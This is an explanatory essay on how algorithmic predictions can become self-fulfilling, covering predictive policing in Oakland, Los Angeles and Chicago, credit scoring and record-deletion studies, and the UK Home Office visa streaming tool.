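Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate where people actually used drugs, they created a synthetic population of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the city, then used a national health survey to estimate each resident's drug use.

Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, which are mostly poor and non-white, as in the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac simulated where the algorithm would have sent patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

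The first simulation shows copied bias. Its patrols had no effect on the 2011 records, so the predictions could not be self-fulfilling. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and included these extra crimes in the data for later days. Compared with the first simulation, the gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted areas and the lower rate elsewhere then kept growing.

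PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That was a sensible choice, and it means the Oakland results do not describe how the company's customers used the product. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions.

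Other critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates had placed them. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. Lum also correctly points out that the second simulation would show a feedback loop even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. However, the 20% increase was an assumption, and nobody had measured how much more drug crime an extra patrol finds.

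### Two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The officer therefore visits each area in proportion to its past records, and can add records only for the area visited that day.

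Suppose first that a visit is equally likely to uncover a crime in either area, and that each area has one crime on record. The first discovery is as likely to come from A as from B. If it comes from A, the record is 2 to 1 and the officer goes to A on two days out of three. After two discoveries, the record is 3 to 1, 2 to 2 or 1 to 3, each with a probability of one third. After 100 discoveries, all 101 possible splits are equally likely. Each area's share of the recorded crimes eventually settles down, but A's share may settle at 90% even though the two areas have the same crime rate.

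A longer history has more influence on the outcome and reduces the effect of early luck. If old patrol habits have left 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share will most likely be between 50% and 70%, with an average of 60%. The urn does not make this false difference larger, but no amount of further patrolling will reliably remove it.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If nA and nB are the numbers of crimes on record, the probability that the next discovery comes from B is

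0.11 nB / (0.10 nA + 0.11 nB).

This formula includes the records because they determine where the officer goes. The table starts with 50 recorded crimes in each area and shows the expected results of four rounds of 1,000 patrols. The patrols in each round are divided among the areas according to the records at the start of that round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Found in A | Found in B | Record afterwards (A, B) |
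|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 100, 105 |
| 2 | 488 | 512 | 49 | 56 | 149, 161 |
| 3 | 480 | 520 | 48 | 57 | 197, 219 |
| 4 | 474 | 526 | 47 | 58 | 244, 276 |

Ensign and colleagues define good policing as patrolling each area in proportion to its crime, which would give B about 524 of every 1,000 patrols. By the fourth round B gets more than that, and its share keeps rising because its record always grows by a larger percentage than A's. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer's visits will converge on B alone, however small the difference in crime rates.

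A tiny difference in crime rates guarantees a runaway loop in theory, but the loop may develop so slowly that a police chief never sees it. At the rates in the table, B would need more than 2,000 rounds to reach two thirds of the patrols, which would take about 60 years for a force that sent out 100 patrols a day.

The loop speeds up if the software ignores old records, as PredPol did by training on a limited period. With fewer old crimes in the data, each newly discovered crime has more influence on the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They took the crime rates from Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it received almost all of them.

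Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the Oakland example, the paper's formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60% instead of 56.7%, a much smaller error than 100%. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when Ensign and colleagues ran it with both kinds of data.

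The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If a visible patrol keeps burglars away, the prediction is partly self-defeating, and the record for that area may grow more slowly.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that requires no change to the prediction software. Before adding a discovered crime to the data, the police draw a second ball from the urn and keep the new record only if the two balls have different colours. They therefore discard a larger share of the discoveries from areas they patrol more often.

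Suppose area A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and area B gets 100, and that a patrol in either area finds a crime 10% of the time. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves 9 from each, which removes the false difference from the data. Another option is to keep all the records and divide each area's total by its share of patrols, just as a benefits agency can divide the number of errors it finds by the number of claims it reviewed. Survey statisticians make the same kind of adjustment when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample.

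Reported crimes are not discounted in this way, since they do not depend on that day's patrol. The police therefore have to record how they learned of each crime as well as where they patrolled. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The busier area's share of patrols varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct 56.7% once it was applied, although the results were still noisy.

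Correcting arrest records for the number of patrols assumes that officers find crime at the rate it occurs. If officers in area A search every teenager they meet and officers in area B mostly drive past, this correction will not make the two areas comparable. The correction also cannot supply data about a place that officers never visit.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The best field evidence comes from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps marking twenty boxes to visit when they had time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map made by either software or a crime analyst, and they did not know which.

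At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. R Street notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, then used the trial to compare arrests on days with and without the software's maps. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were the same or slightly lower on days with the maps, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on those days.

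This looks like the detection route, but the software may have chosen boxes with more crime, so Brantingham and colleagues divided arrests by recorded crimes.

| Arrests per recorded crime inside the boxes | Analysts' maps | Software's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. The figures suggest that officers made more arrests because there was more crime in the boxes, not because the software had made them keener to arrest people. This inference holds as long as the crime count is independent of the patrols. The count included all types of crime, so if officers added offences they discovered themselves, crimes and arrests could have risen together and left the ratio of arrests to crimes unchanged.

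The trial tested whether the software led to more biased arrests than human analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether arrests were already biased under both methods. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. They warn that the results might not hold for a system that predicts arrests, or one that predicts crimes police can choose whether to pursue.

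The experiment had a further weakness as a test of feedback because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions. An offence found on a software day went into the crime records that the analysts could consult the next day, so any feedback loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. Reviewing this research in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also observe that Brantingham and colleagues did not examine how patrols became concentrated over a long period. The trial is good evidence against an immediate rise in biased arrests from a system that targets property crime, but it cannot show whether the urn model is right.

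### When only victims supply the data

Police can exclude crimes that officers discover themselves from the data they give the software. This removes the most direct way that patrols affect the data, but the data will still be misleading if some victims are less willing than others to call the police.

Suppose one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 40% of them, while another has 60 and residents report 80%. The police record 40 in the first district and 48 in the second, so the software sends more patrols to the safer one. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem with survey data from Bogotá. Predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more, some of which had only medium levels of crime.

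Patrols in the simulation do not affect what people report, so these predictions are wrong but not self-fulfilling. They could become self-fulfilling if, for example, residents reported more crimes when officers were nearby. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas to look for suspicious records. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many crimes are missing.

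Human analysts use the same records, so it is often more relevant to compare the software with a simpler map. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes have been densest. They tested eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and data source. Feedback concentrated patrols under all the methods. PredPol's method found the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight combinations and gave Black and white neighbourhoods the most equal shares of police in five.

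Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and could become worse over a longer period, but their results are mixed. By one measure of racial bias, the hot-spot map based on a single month of data changed fastest in most settings. In some settings the bias was towards sending too many police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. We therefore cannot tell which group a feedback loop will harm without looking at the city's own records.

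The simulation probably exaggerates the strength of the loop. It gives one officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two officers a 75% chance. Real officers detect a far smaller share of burglaries, which happen indoors.

### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was on the Strategic Subject List, which the press called the "heat list". The list began as a list of people at risk of being killed.

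Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation. The model counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, and also counted indirect links through a third person. The police listed 426 people in March 2013, after staff reviewed the results.

District commanders received the names but little guidance on how to help the people on the list. Most told their officers to visit listed people at home or approach them if they noticed them on the street. A meeting that Saunders and colleagues attended included advice to look for ways to detain listed people for longer, even though the model predicted who might be murdered.

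Because staff had left some people with high scores off the list, Saunders and colleagues could compare the listed people with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories. The following year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. Officers were about 50% more likely to record a contact with them, but the difference in their overall chance of arrest was not statistically significant.

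Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on nine arrests of listed people and five in the comparison group, and it depends on statistical adjustments for remaining differences between the groups. It is evidence of an effect, but the size is very uncertain.

### How the list could have led to arrests

The list might have caused violence, for instance if constant police attention made it harder for people to leave a gang. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews, and listed people were not shot more often, but the dates of the shootings were inconclusive. The files gave a date for only five of the nine cases, and four of those five shootings happened after the list came out.

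Alternatively, officers may have arrested listed people more often because they met them more often. A statistical test gave little support for this, since the extra contact explained hardly any of the difference in arrests for shootings. The police offered a simpler explanation, that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This would be the detection route, but through the choice of suspects instead of streets.

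That explanation fits the evidence best, but it does not mean the arrests were wrong. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the list may have helped detectives find the right people. To know whether it did, we would need the case outcomes and, ideally, a comparison with shootings that detectives investigated without the list. If detectives had two equally plausible suspects and arrested the one on the list, the arrest would be little evidence that the score was accurate.

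The first model predicted who would be killed, so an arrest for a shooting also did not confirm its prediction. Only three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were killed within a year, though that rate is far higher than in the general population. Later versions predicted who would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or offender in a shooting. If the police identified offenders by their arrests, every shooting arrest that the list helped bring about now counted as a correct prediction.

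The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar accusation in the mathbabe post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), writing that the police arrested people on their lists and then cited the number of listed people among those arrested as proof of accuracy. According to Saunders and colleagues, the model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. We cannot tell how much the list contributed to its own success rate without knowing how many of these people were victims and how many were arrested.

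### What the inspector found

By July 2018, the Chicago police had given 399,412 people a risk score. The model scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for minor offences, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). A gunshot victim with no arrests got no score, although the model was also supposed to predict who would become a victim.

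The scores depended partly on arrests for violence and illegal weapons, and the model treated an arrest as proof of guilt even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. If an officer arrested an innocent man because of his score, the arrest could have raised the man's next score.

But that loop could not operate for much of the programme, because the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The outdated scores caused a different harm, because people who had stayed out of trouble for years kept their old scores, and all Chicago officers could see them. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports, which gave other agencies access to them.

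One district commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed members. Some people with high scores received an official warning, after which prosecutors could charge them more harshly if the police arrested them again. Two people who had done the same thing could therefore end up with different criminal records, and the one with the higher score would appear more dangerous.

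The inspector did not measure how often any of this happened. The police were already closing the programme and ended it on 1 November 2019, but said they might develop similar models in future.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Police forces have abandoned many of the best-known systems. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, a year after closing LASER, its programme for predicting individual offenders. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, also in 2020. The European Union now prohibits some predictions about whether a particular person will commit a crime.

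In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to list likely future offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies described orders to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office paid $105,000 to four residents, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again, according to R Street.

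Some of these products may have been too inaccurate for their predictions to become self-fulfilling. R Street cites an analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, that found almost none matched a reported crime. If patrols had often confirmed predictions by recording crimes where they were sent, many more of the predictions should have looked correct.

Place-based prediction continues under other names. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's customers and includes forecasting in a wider set of police products. Some cities use risk terrain modelling, which estimates risk from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and empty buildings. R Street prefers it because outsiders can inspect the method. Patrols do not increase the number of liquor stores in an area, so this method should be less prone to feedback, provided that the police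 do not keep recalculating each feature's importance from crimes they discovered themselves.

Police departments are also adopting AI for other work, such as drafting reports and analysing evidence (Watford, 2026, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*). The US Border Patrol has secretive units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who pull those people over and may search their cars. The drivers are not suspected of any specific crime, according to a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. If the units judge their predictions by what officers find in these cars, they will need to compare that with what officers find in cars stopped at random.

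## Credit scores and default

Credit scoring is a promising place to look for the causal route because an expensive loan can change whether someone pays, whereas an extra patrol mostly changes what the police record. A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. Software calculates it from credit reports, the files in which companies called credit bureaus collect people's loans, late payments and bankruptcies. The best-known American score, from the firm FICO, runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk.

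In *The Scored Society*, the American law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) write that scores can create "the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". They argue that a poor score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely. They did not measure this effect, but cite a 2008 law review article on mortgages, which argues that banks give risky borrowers harsher terms and so make default more likely.

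They also argue that people who face discrimination have more trouble paying their bills, and that scoring models then treat the late payments as neutral facts. This copies existing bias into the scores, but it is not self-fulfilling unless the scores themselves make it harder for people to pay.

### From a low score to a missed payment

Citron and Pasquale claim that a low credit score leads a lender to charge more or refuse the loan. The higher payment then strains the borrower's budget, the borrower misses a payment, the lender reports it, and the score falls further. Lenders routinely use scores to set terms and report missed payments, but the claim that the higher payment causes the borrower to miss one needs evidence.

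Suppose Nadia wants to borrow $10,000 for three years. At 8% interest, she would pay about $313 a month. Because of her credit score, the lender charges 24%, and she pays about $392. The difference is $79 a month, or roughly $2,840 over the loan.

If Nadia has $350 left each month after her other bills, she can afford the first loan but not the second. With $500 left she could afford either, and with $250 neither. The price therefore affects the outcome only for borrowers whose spare money falls between the two monthly payments. Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers with Nadia's score.

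| Money left each month | Borrowers | At 8% | At 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $313 | 15 | Default | Default |
| $313 to $392 | 5 | Repay | Default |
| More than $392 | 80 | Repay | Repay |

The lender charges all 100 borrowers 24% interest, and 20 of them default. If the score predicted a 20% default rate, it looks exactly right, even though the interest rate caused five of the defaults. The lender's files don't distinguish those five borrowers from the other fifteen. Without those five defaults, the rate would have been 15%, and the score would still have been mostly right.

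If the lender instead turns Nadia down, she cannot default on its loan, so the lender cannot test its prediction on that loan. She might still default on another debt, for instance if she borrows from a more expensive lender or loses her job because she cannot repair her car.

### Randomised interest rates in South Africa

Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but this is weak evidence that high rates cause default, because lenders charge them to people who already look risky. People who accept an expensive loan may also be more desperate than those who decline it, in ways credit reports don't show. Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these explanations with an experiment in *Observing Unobservables*.

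In 2003 a large South African lender, which typically charged about 200% a year, wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered an interest rate that researchers had chosen at random within limits set by the client's risk category. The lender approved 4,348 of the 5,028 people who applied. Software revealed the actual rate only after approval, and in 41% of cases it was lower than the rate in the letter. Some people who had accepted the same offer therefore got different rates by chance, so any systematic difference in how they repaid must come from the rate itself.

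The interest rate had little visible effect on default. Karlan and Zinman made eight estimates, using three measures of default and an index that combined them. In seven, lower rates were associated with less default, as Citron and Pasquale would expect, but only one estimate was even marginally significant. That estimate implies that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduces the time borrowers spend in arrears by 3%. A cut of 3.5 points, the average discount in the trial, would reduce it by about a tenth.

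A second surprise had a larger effect. The lender told 47% of borrowers that they would keep their low rate on future loans for a year if they stayed in good standing, and these borrowers defaulted 13% to 21% less than average, depending on the measure. People evidently repay partly to protect their access to cheap credit, so a low score that already rules it out might encourage default even when the borrower can afford the payments. This is an inference, because the lender offered borrowers a reward and took nothing away.

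The interest rates were extreme, but the trial strained budgets less than one might expect from those rates. The median loan was 1,000 rand, or about $150, and most loans lasted four months. If borrowers repaid in equal instalments, with interest on the remaining balance, a cut from 11.75% to 8.25% a month would lower each instalment by 7%, from about 328 to 304 rand, whereas Nadia's payment rises by 25%. The trial also excluded new clients, and the lender's first-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as its repeat borrowers. The interest rate could matter more to first-time borrowers, or on longer loans.

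### When the bad mark disappears

Most countries with credit bureaus require them to erase records of default after a set period. When a record is erased, the person's score can improve immediately although nothing else has changed. If low scores cause many defaults, people should default less often after the erasure.

American credit bureaus remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay part of what they owe, after seven years. They remove Chapter 7 bankruptcies, in which people give up assets and have their debts cancelled, after ten. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups around the seven-year mark. Removal raised credit scores by 9 points, from an average of 594. Over three years, it raised credit card limits by $1,328, from an average of $2,784, and card balances by $781. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*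 (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017), which also covered debts that lenders had written off, found increases in all three.

Bad marks on a credit report clearly restrict borrowing, but it is less clear that they cause default. In 2004 the economist David Musto reported that people's scores rose when a bankruptcy was removed from their reports, but that the removal had harmful effects after about 18 months. Easier credit seemed to lead people back into financial trouble, whereas if the mark were self-fulfilling, removing it should have helped them. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no such reversal within three years.

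Until October 2003, Sweden's main credit bureau deleted records of unpaid debts at the end of the year in which the records turned three, so they lasted about three and a half years on average. It then began deleting each record after exactly three years. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, used this change to compare people whose records were deleted after three years with people whose records were kept about five months longer.

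After the bureau deleted a person's last bad entry, the estimated probability of default in their file fell by 14 percentage points on average. Loan applications nearly doubled, and credit scores stayed better than before for at least two years. According to an earlier version of *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, fewer than 27% of people defaulted again in that time. The entries may have exaggerated the risk, since some were for parking tickets or forgotten bills for as little as 100 kronor, about $13. Alternatively, people may have taken more care once they had a clean record to lose, which would support Citron and Pasquale.

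But one to two years later, those who had waited only three years were more likely to default than those who had waited longer. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people judged the penalty for default by their own experience, and worried less about it if their own penalty had been short. The evidence comes mainly from a large sample of pawnshop customers, because the sample of ordinary Swedes was too small to show the effect reliably. Defaults in the whole population fell slightly, perhaps because banks had begun to demand better scores.

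### Who pays when lenders know less

Chile made a much larger deletion in February 2012, when a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for everyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The law covered 21% of adults and, according to press reports, was meant to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained two sets of machine-learning models to predict default, one with the deleted records and one without. They compared the predictions to see who would look safer or riskier to banks under the law. Former defaulters looked safer, but 61% of people looked riskier, mostly because banks could no longer tell them apart from defaulters. Borrowing rose by about 12% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who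 looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, with a proportionally larger fall among people with lower incomes.

The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to almost 35% within a year. Some of the increase fell on people who had always paid on time, so if high interest rates cause default, the law may have led some of them to default. Liberman and colleagues did not test this, but they found that within three years almost as many Chileans had a reported default as before the law. Many people whose records the law had cleared must have defaulted again, but without a comparison group we cannot tell whether more or fewer would have done so if their records had not been cleared.

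In 2017, American credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people who lost such a record had 6% higher card limits a year later, and about as much extra card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which these records had been common. Seth Zimmerman, one of Liberman's co-authors, warns in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restricting information often hurts "the kinds of people you intend to help".

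These studies support the first step of Citron and Pasquale's argument, because they clearly show that lenders respond to bad marks. None of them shows that removing a mark makes the same person less likely to default.

### Medical debt and machine learning

Some negative marks on credit reports have no detectable effect on borrowers. In April 2023, US credit bureaus deleted medical debts of less than $500 that had gone to debt collectors from people's reports. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose debts had been just below and just above that limit. It found no improvement over two years in credit scores, credit limits, repayment or the use of payday loans. The first-year estimates make an average credit score gain of more than about 5.5 points unlikely.

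To find out why, Duarte and colleagues trained decision trees, the type of machine-learning model Rotterdam used, to predict default from credit reports with and without the medical debts. The two versions performed almost identically. Details of small medical debts were about as useful as random numbers, and larger medical debts also added almost nothing. A lender who already knows how someone pays their cards and car loan learns little from an unpaid hospital bill, so the bill is unlikely to become a self-fulfilling label.

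The exception was people with low incomes and short credit histories. Medical debt could still change their predicted risk, because the models had little else to go on, but the change was unrelated to whether they would repay. If a lender charged such a person more because of it, and the higher price caused a default, the case would fit even Merton's narrower definition. Such cases would barely affect a test of the model's accuracy across all borrowers, since most people have longer histories.

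Removing a detail from a credit model can also raise the predicted risk of default for the people its removal was meant to protect. When Liberman and colleagues used their Chilean models to simulate a ban on gender information, the predicted risk rose disproportionately for women, who would presumably have had to pay more or borrow less.

### The loans nobody made

Lenders face the selective labels problem too. The South African lender refused half of its new applicants, so it never found out how many of them would have repaid.

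Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with a technique called reject inference, which estimates how those applicants would have behaved and adds the estimates to the training data. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 25 of them (5%) default. Its model predicts that 20% of the 500 people it refused would have defaulted. The lender adds these 500 estimated outcomes, including 100 defaults, to its data and retrains the model.

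If only 10% would have defaulted, the data now contain 50 too many defaults, all assigned to people who never received a loan. The new model will tend to reproduce the old one's predictions because it was trained on them. This is the record route. More cautious versions of the technique use credit reports to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders. This is real evidence, but it covers only people who borrowed elsewhere, possibly at a price that made default more likely.

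A lender can get better evidence by approving some applicants below its cut-off at random. If it lent to 200 of the 500 refused applicants and 20 defaulted, it could estimate the true default rate at roughly 6% to 15% and reject its model's estimate of 20%. With 50 loans and five defaults, the range would be about 3% to 22%, which is too wide to rule out the model's estimate.

The lender could also vary the interest rate at random, charging half of these borrowers 8% and the other half 24%. It would need around 900 loans at each rate to reliably detect a gap as small as the one in Nadia's group, between default rates of 15% and 20%. Such experiments cost money and leave some people with debts they cannot repay, so a lender has good reason to keep the loans small. But small loans strain borrowers' budgets less, so they may hide the effect of the interest rate on default.

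### Flats, insurance and jobs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Does bankruptcy hurt an individual's ability to be hired or borrow money?*, landlords and employers also increasingly look at credit reports. Someone who loses a job offer over an old debt also loses the wages that could have paid it. The employer would not know it had contributed to the next default, nor would the lender know that the employer had seen the report.

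Insurers also use credit information. Citron and Pasquale describe a lawsuit in which customers accused Allstate of using a credit scoring procedure that discriminated against about five million Black and Hispanic people. Allstate agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement and let the customers' experts criticise and improve its future models. Citron and Pasquale extend their claim to people whom a score marks as reckless drivers. A higher premium does not cause crashes, but it leaves drivers less money for loan payments, so an insurer's prediction about accidents could help make a lender's prediction about default come true.

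In a WBUR report, Kayce Atencio says he could not rent an apartment because medical debt had ruined his credit. If the landlord relied on a score, Atencio may have lost the apartment over debts that are almost no help in predicting whether a person repays loans. Duarte and colleagues did not examine whether medical debts predict unpaid rent.

The evidence on jobs is better and, for the United States, reassuring. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used tax records to follow 3.5 million people and found that removing a bankruptcy from their credit reports hardly affected their work. The estimates rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points after three years. Employment did not change noticeably in the 11 states that restricted employers' credit checks. Bankruptcy was also useless as a sign of a bad employee, since people whose bankruptcy had recently disappeared from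 their reports were about as likely as others in similar jobs to be with the same employer three years later.

The findings from Sweden are again different. Dobbie and colleagues cite research on Swedish pawnshop borrowers which found that removing default records raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the following year. They suggest that a bad mark matters more in Sweden because far fewer people there fall behind on their debts. A credit record meant to predict missed payments therefore reduced these borrowers' incomes. Some of them very likely missed payments as a result, but the earnings figures do not show whether they did.

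### The lenders' reply

Lenders have a strong case for credit scoring, starting with access to credit. Before scoring, staff at banks and shops judged for themselves whom to trust and could act freely on their prejudices. Dobbie and colleagues summarise supporters' view that credit reports expanded lending to minority communities that banks had long shut out. In Chile, total borrowing fell when lenders lost information, which supports part of this argument but does not show that lenders price risk fairly when they have that information.

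The alternative to an expensive loan is sometimes no loan at all. Suppose the lender in Nadia's case loses $8,000 on each default. At 8% it would earn about $109,000 in interest from the 85 people who repay and lose $120,000 on the other 15, before paying its own costs. It would probably stop lending to people like Nadia. At 24% the interest exceeds the losses by about $170,000, so a rate in between might have covered the lender's costs and caused fewer defaults.

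Lenders answer that if one of them overcharges or refuses people who would have repaid, a competitor can profit by lending to them. This works only if the competitor can identify those people, and it usually consults the same credit reports. The sociologist Rona-Tas (2020), whose examples include consumer credit, argues that predictions can become self-fulfilling when they are "overly successful". If every lender trusts the same score, no one makes the loans that would expose its mistakes. Disagreement between scores helps, because someone with a low score at one bureau may get a loan from a lender that consults another. Citron and Pasquale cite a finding that 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three American bureaus, which they regard as a sign of arbitrariness.

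American bureaus treat their formulas as trade secrets, so outsiders can judge little of this, although European courts have begun to limit such secrecy. The lenders' best argument, which does not depend on the formulas, is that most of the connection between a low score and default exists before anyone sets a price. The South African trial supports this, and so does evidence on bankruptcies that had disappeared from American credit reports. New lenders could no longer see these bankruptcies and so could not charge extra for them. Yet people with a hidden bankruptcy were more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people with similar earlier scores who had never gone bankrupt. The rate was 19.3% for those who had never gone bankrupt and 5.2 percentage points higher for those with a hidden bankruptcy. For mortgages, the rate among those who had never gone bankrupt was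 11.7%, and the gap was 11.1 points.

This is hard to explain if the label itself causes most defaults, but the label may still contribute. These people had spent seven years or more with a visible bankruptcy, and expensive credit during that time may have left them with less savings. The evidence supports the lenders' view for the average borrower. Citron and Pasquale's claim remains plausible for people like Nadia, who could have repaid the cheaper loan, but nobody has counted how many such people there are.

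## Immigration risk ratings in the United Kingdom and the United States

Like lenders, visa officers never see how the people they turn down would have behaved, so they cannot know whether someone refused a visitor visa would have left the UK on time. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, nevertheless counted refusals as a sign of risk when it decided which nationalities needed closer checks. Campaigners argued that this made its "streaming tool" self-fulfilling, but the Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020 before a court could examine the claim. In the United States, immigration officers have used a risk rating to decide whom to detain, and their agency changed the software until it no longer recommended releasing anyone.

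### Red, amber and green

The Home Office processed about 2.9 million visa applications in 2015–16, more than three quarters of them from visitors. From 2015 its streaming tool rated applications green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool twice. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) described it as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) reported that it had become a database that gave scores for nationality, age, occupation, reason for travel and travel history. It also scored applicants on the immigration offences and other "harm" that officials had linked to similar people in the previous 12 months.

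UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Nothing in Bolt's descriptions suggests that the tool learned by itself, but staff updated it with new figures and officers' feedback, which could create the same kind of loop.

The colour determined how much time an application got. The table shows the daily targets for officers at the Home Office's centre in Croydon, south London, and their decisions on visitor visas in January and February 2017.

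| Rating | Target per officer per day | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

In a working day of seven and a half hours, these targets allow six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Officers could use the extra time to verify documents, telephone an employer or interview the applicant's host in the UK.

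Under the rules that Bolt described in 2020, officers could follow the colour without a manager's approval, but they needed it to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without having found anything new against the applicant. In the two months in the table, Croydon's officers went against the colour more than 3,600 times, mostly by granting red applications, and the centre had only five managers to review these decisions.

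### Did the colour influence the decision?

The campaigners cited the gap between green and red as evidence of confirmation bias, meaning that officers looked for reasons to agree with the rating. But the gap would also appear if the tool were good at identifying weak applications, or if officers found more problems in red applications because they spent three times as long on them.

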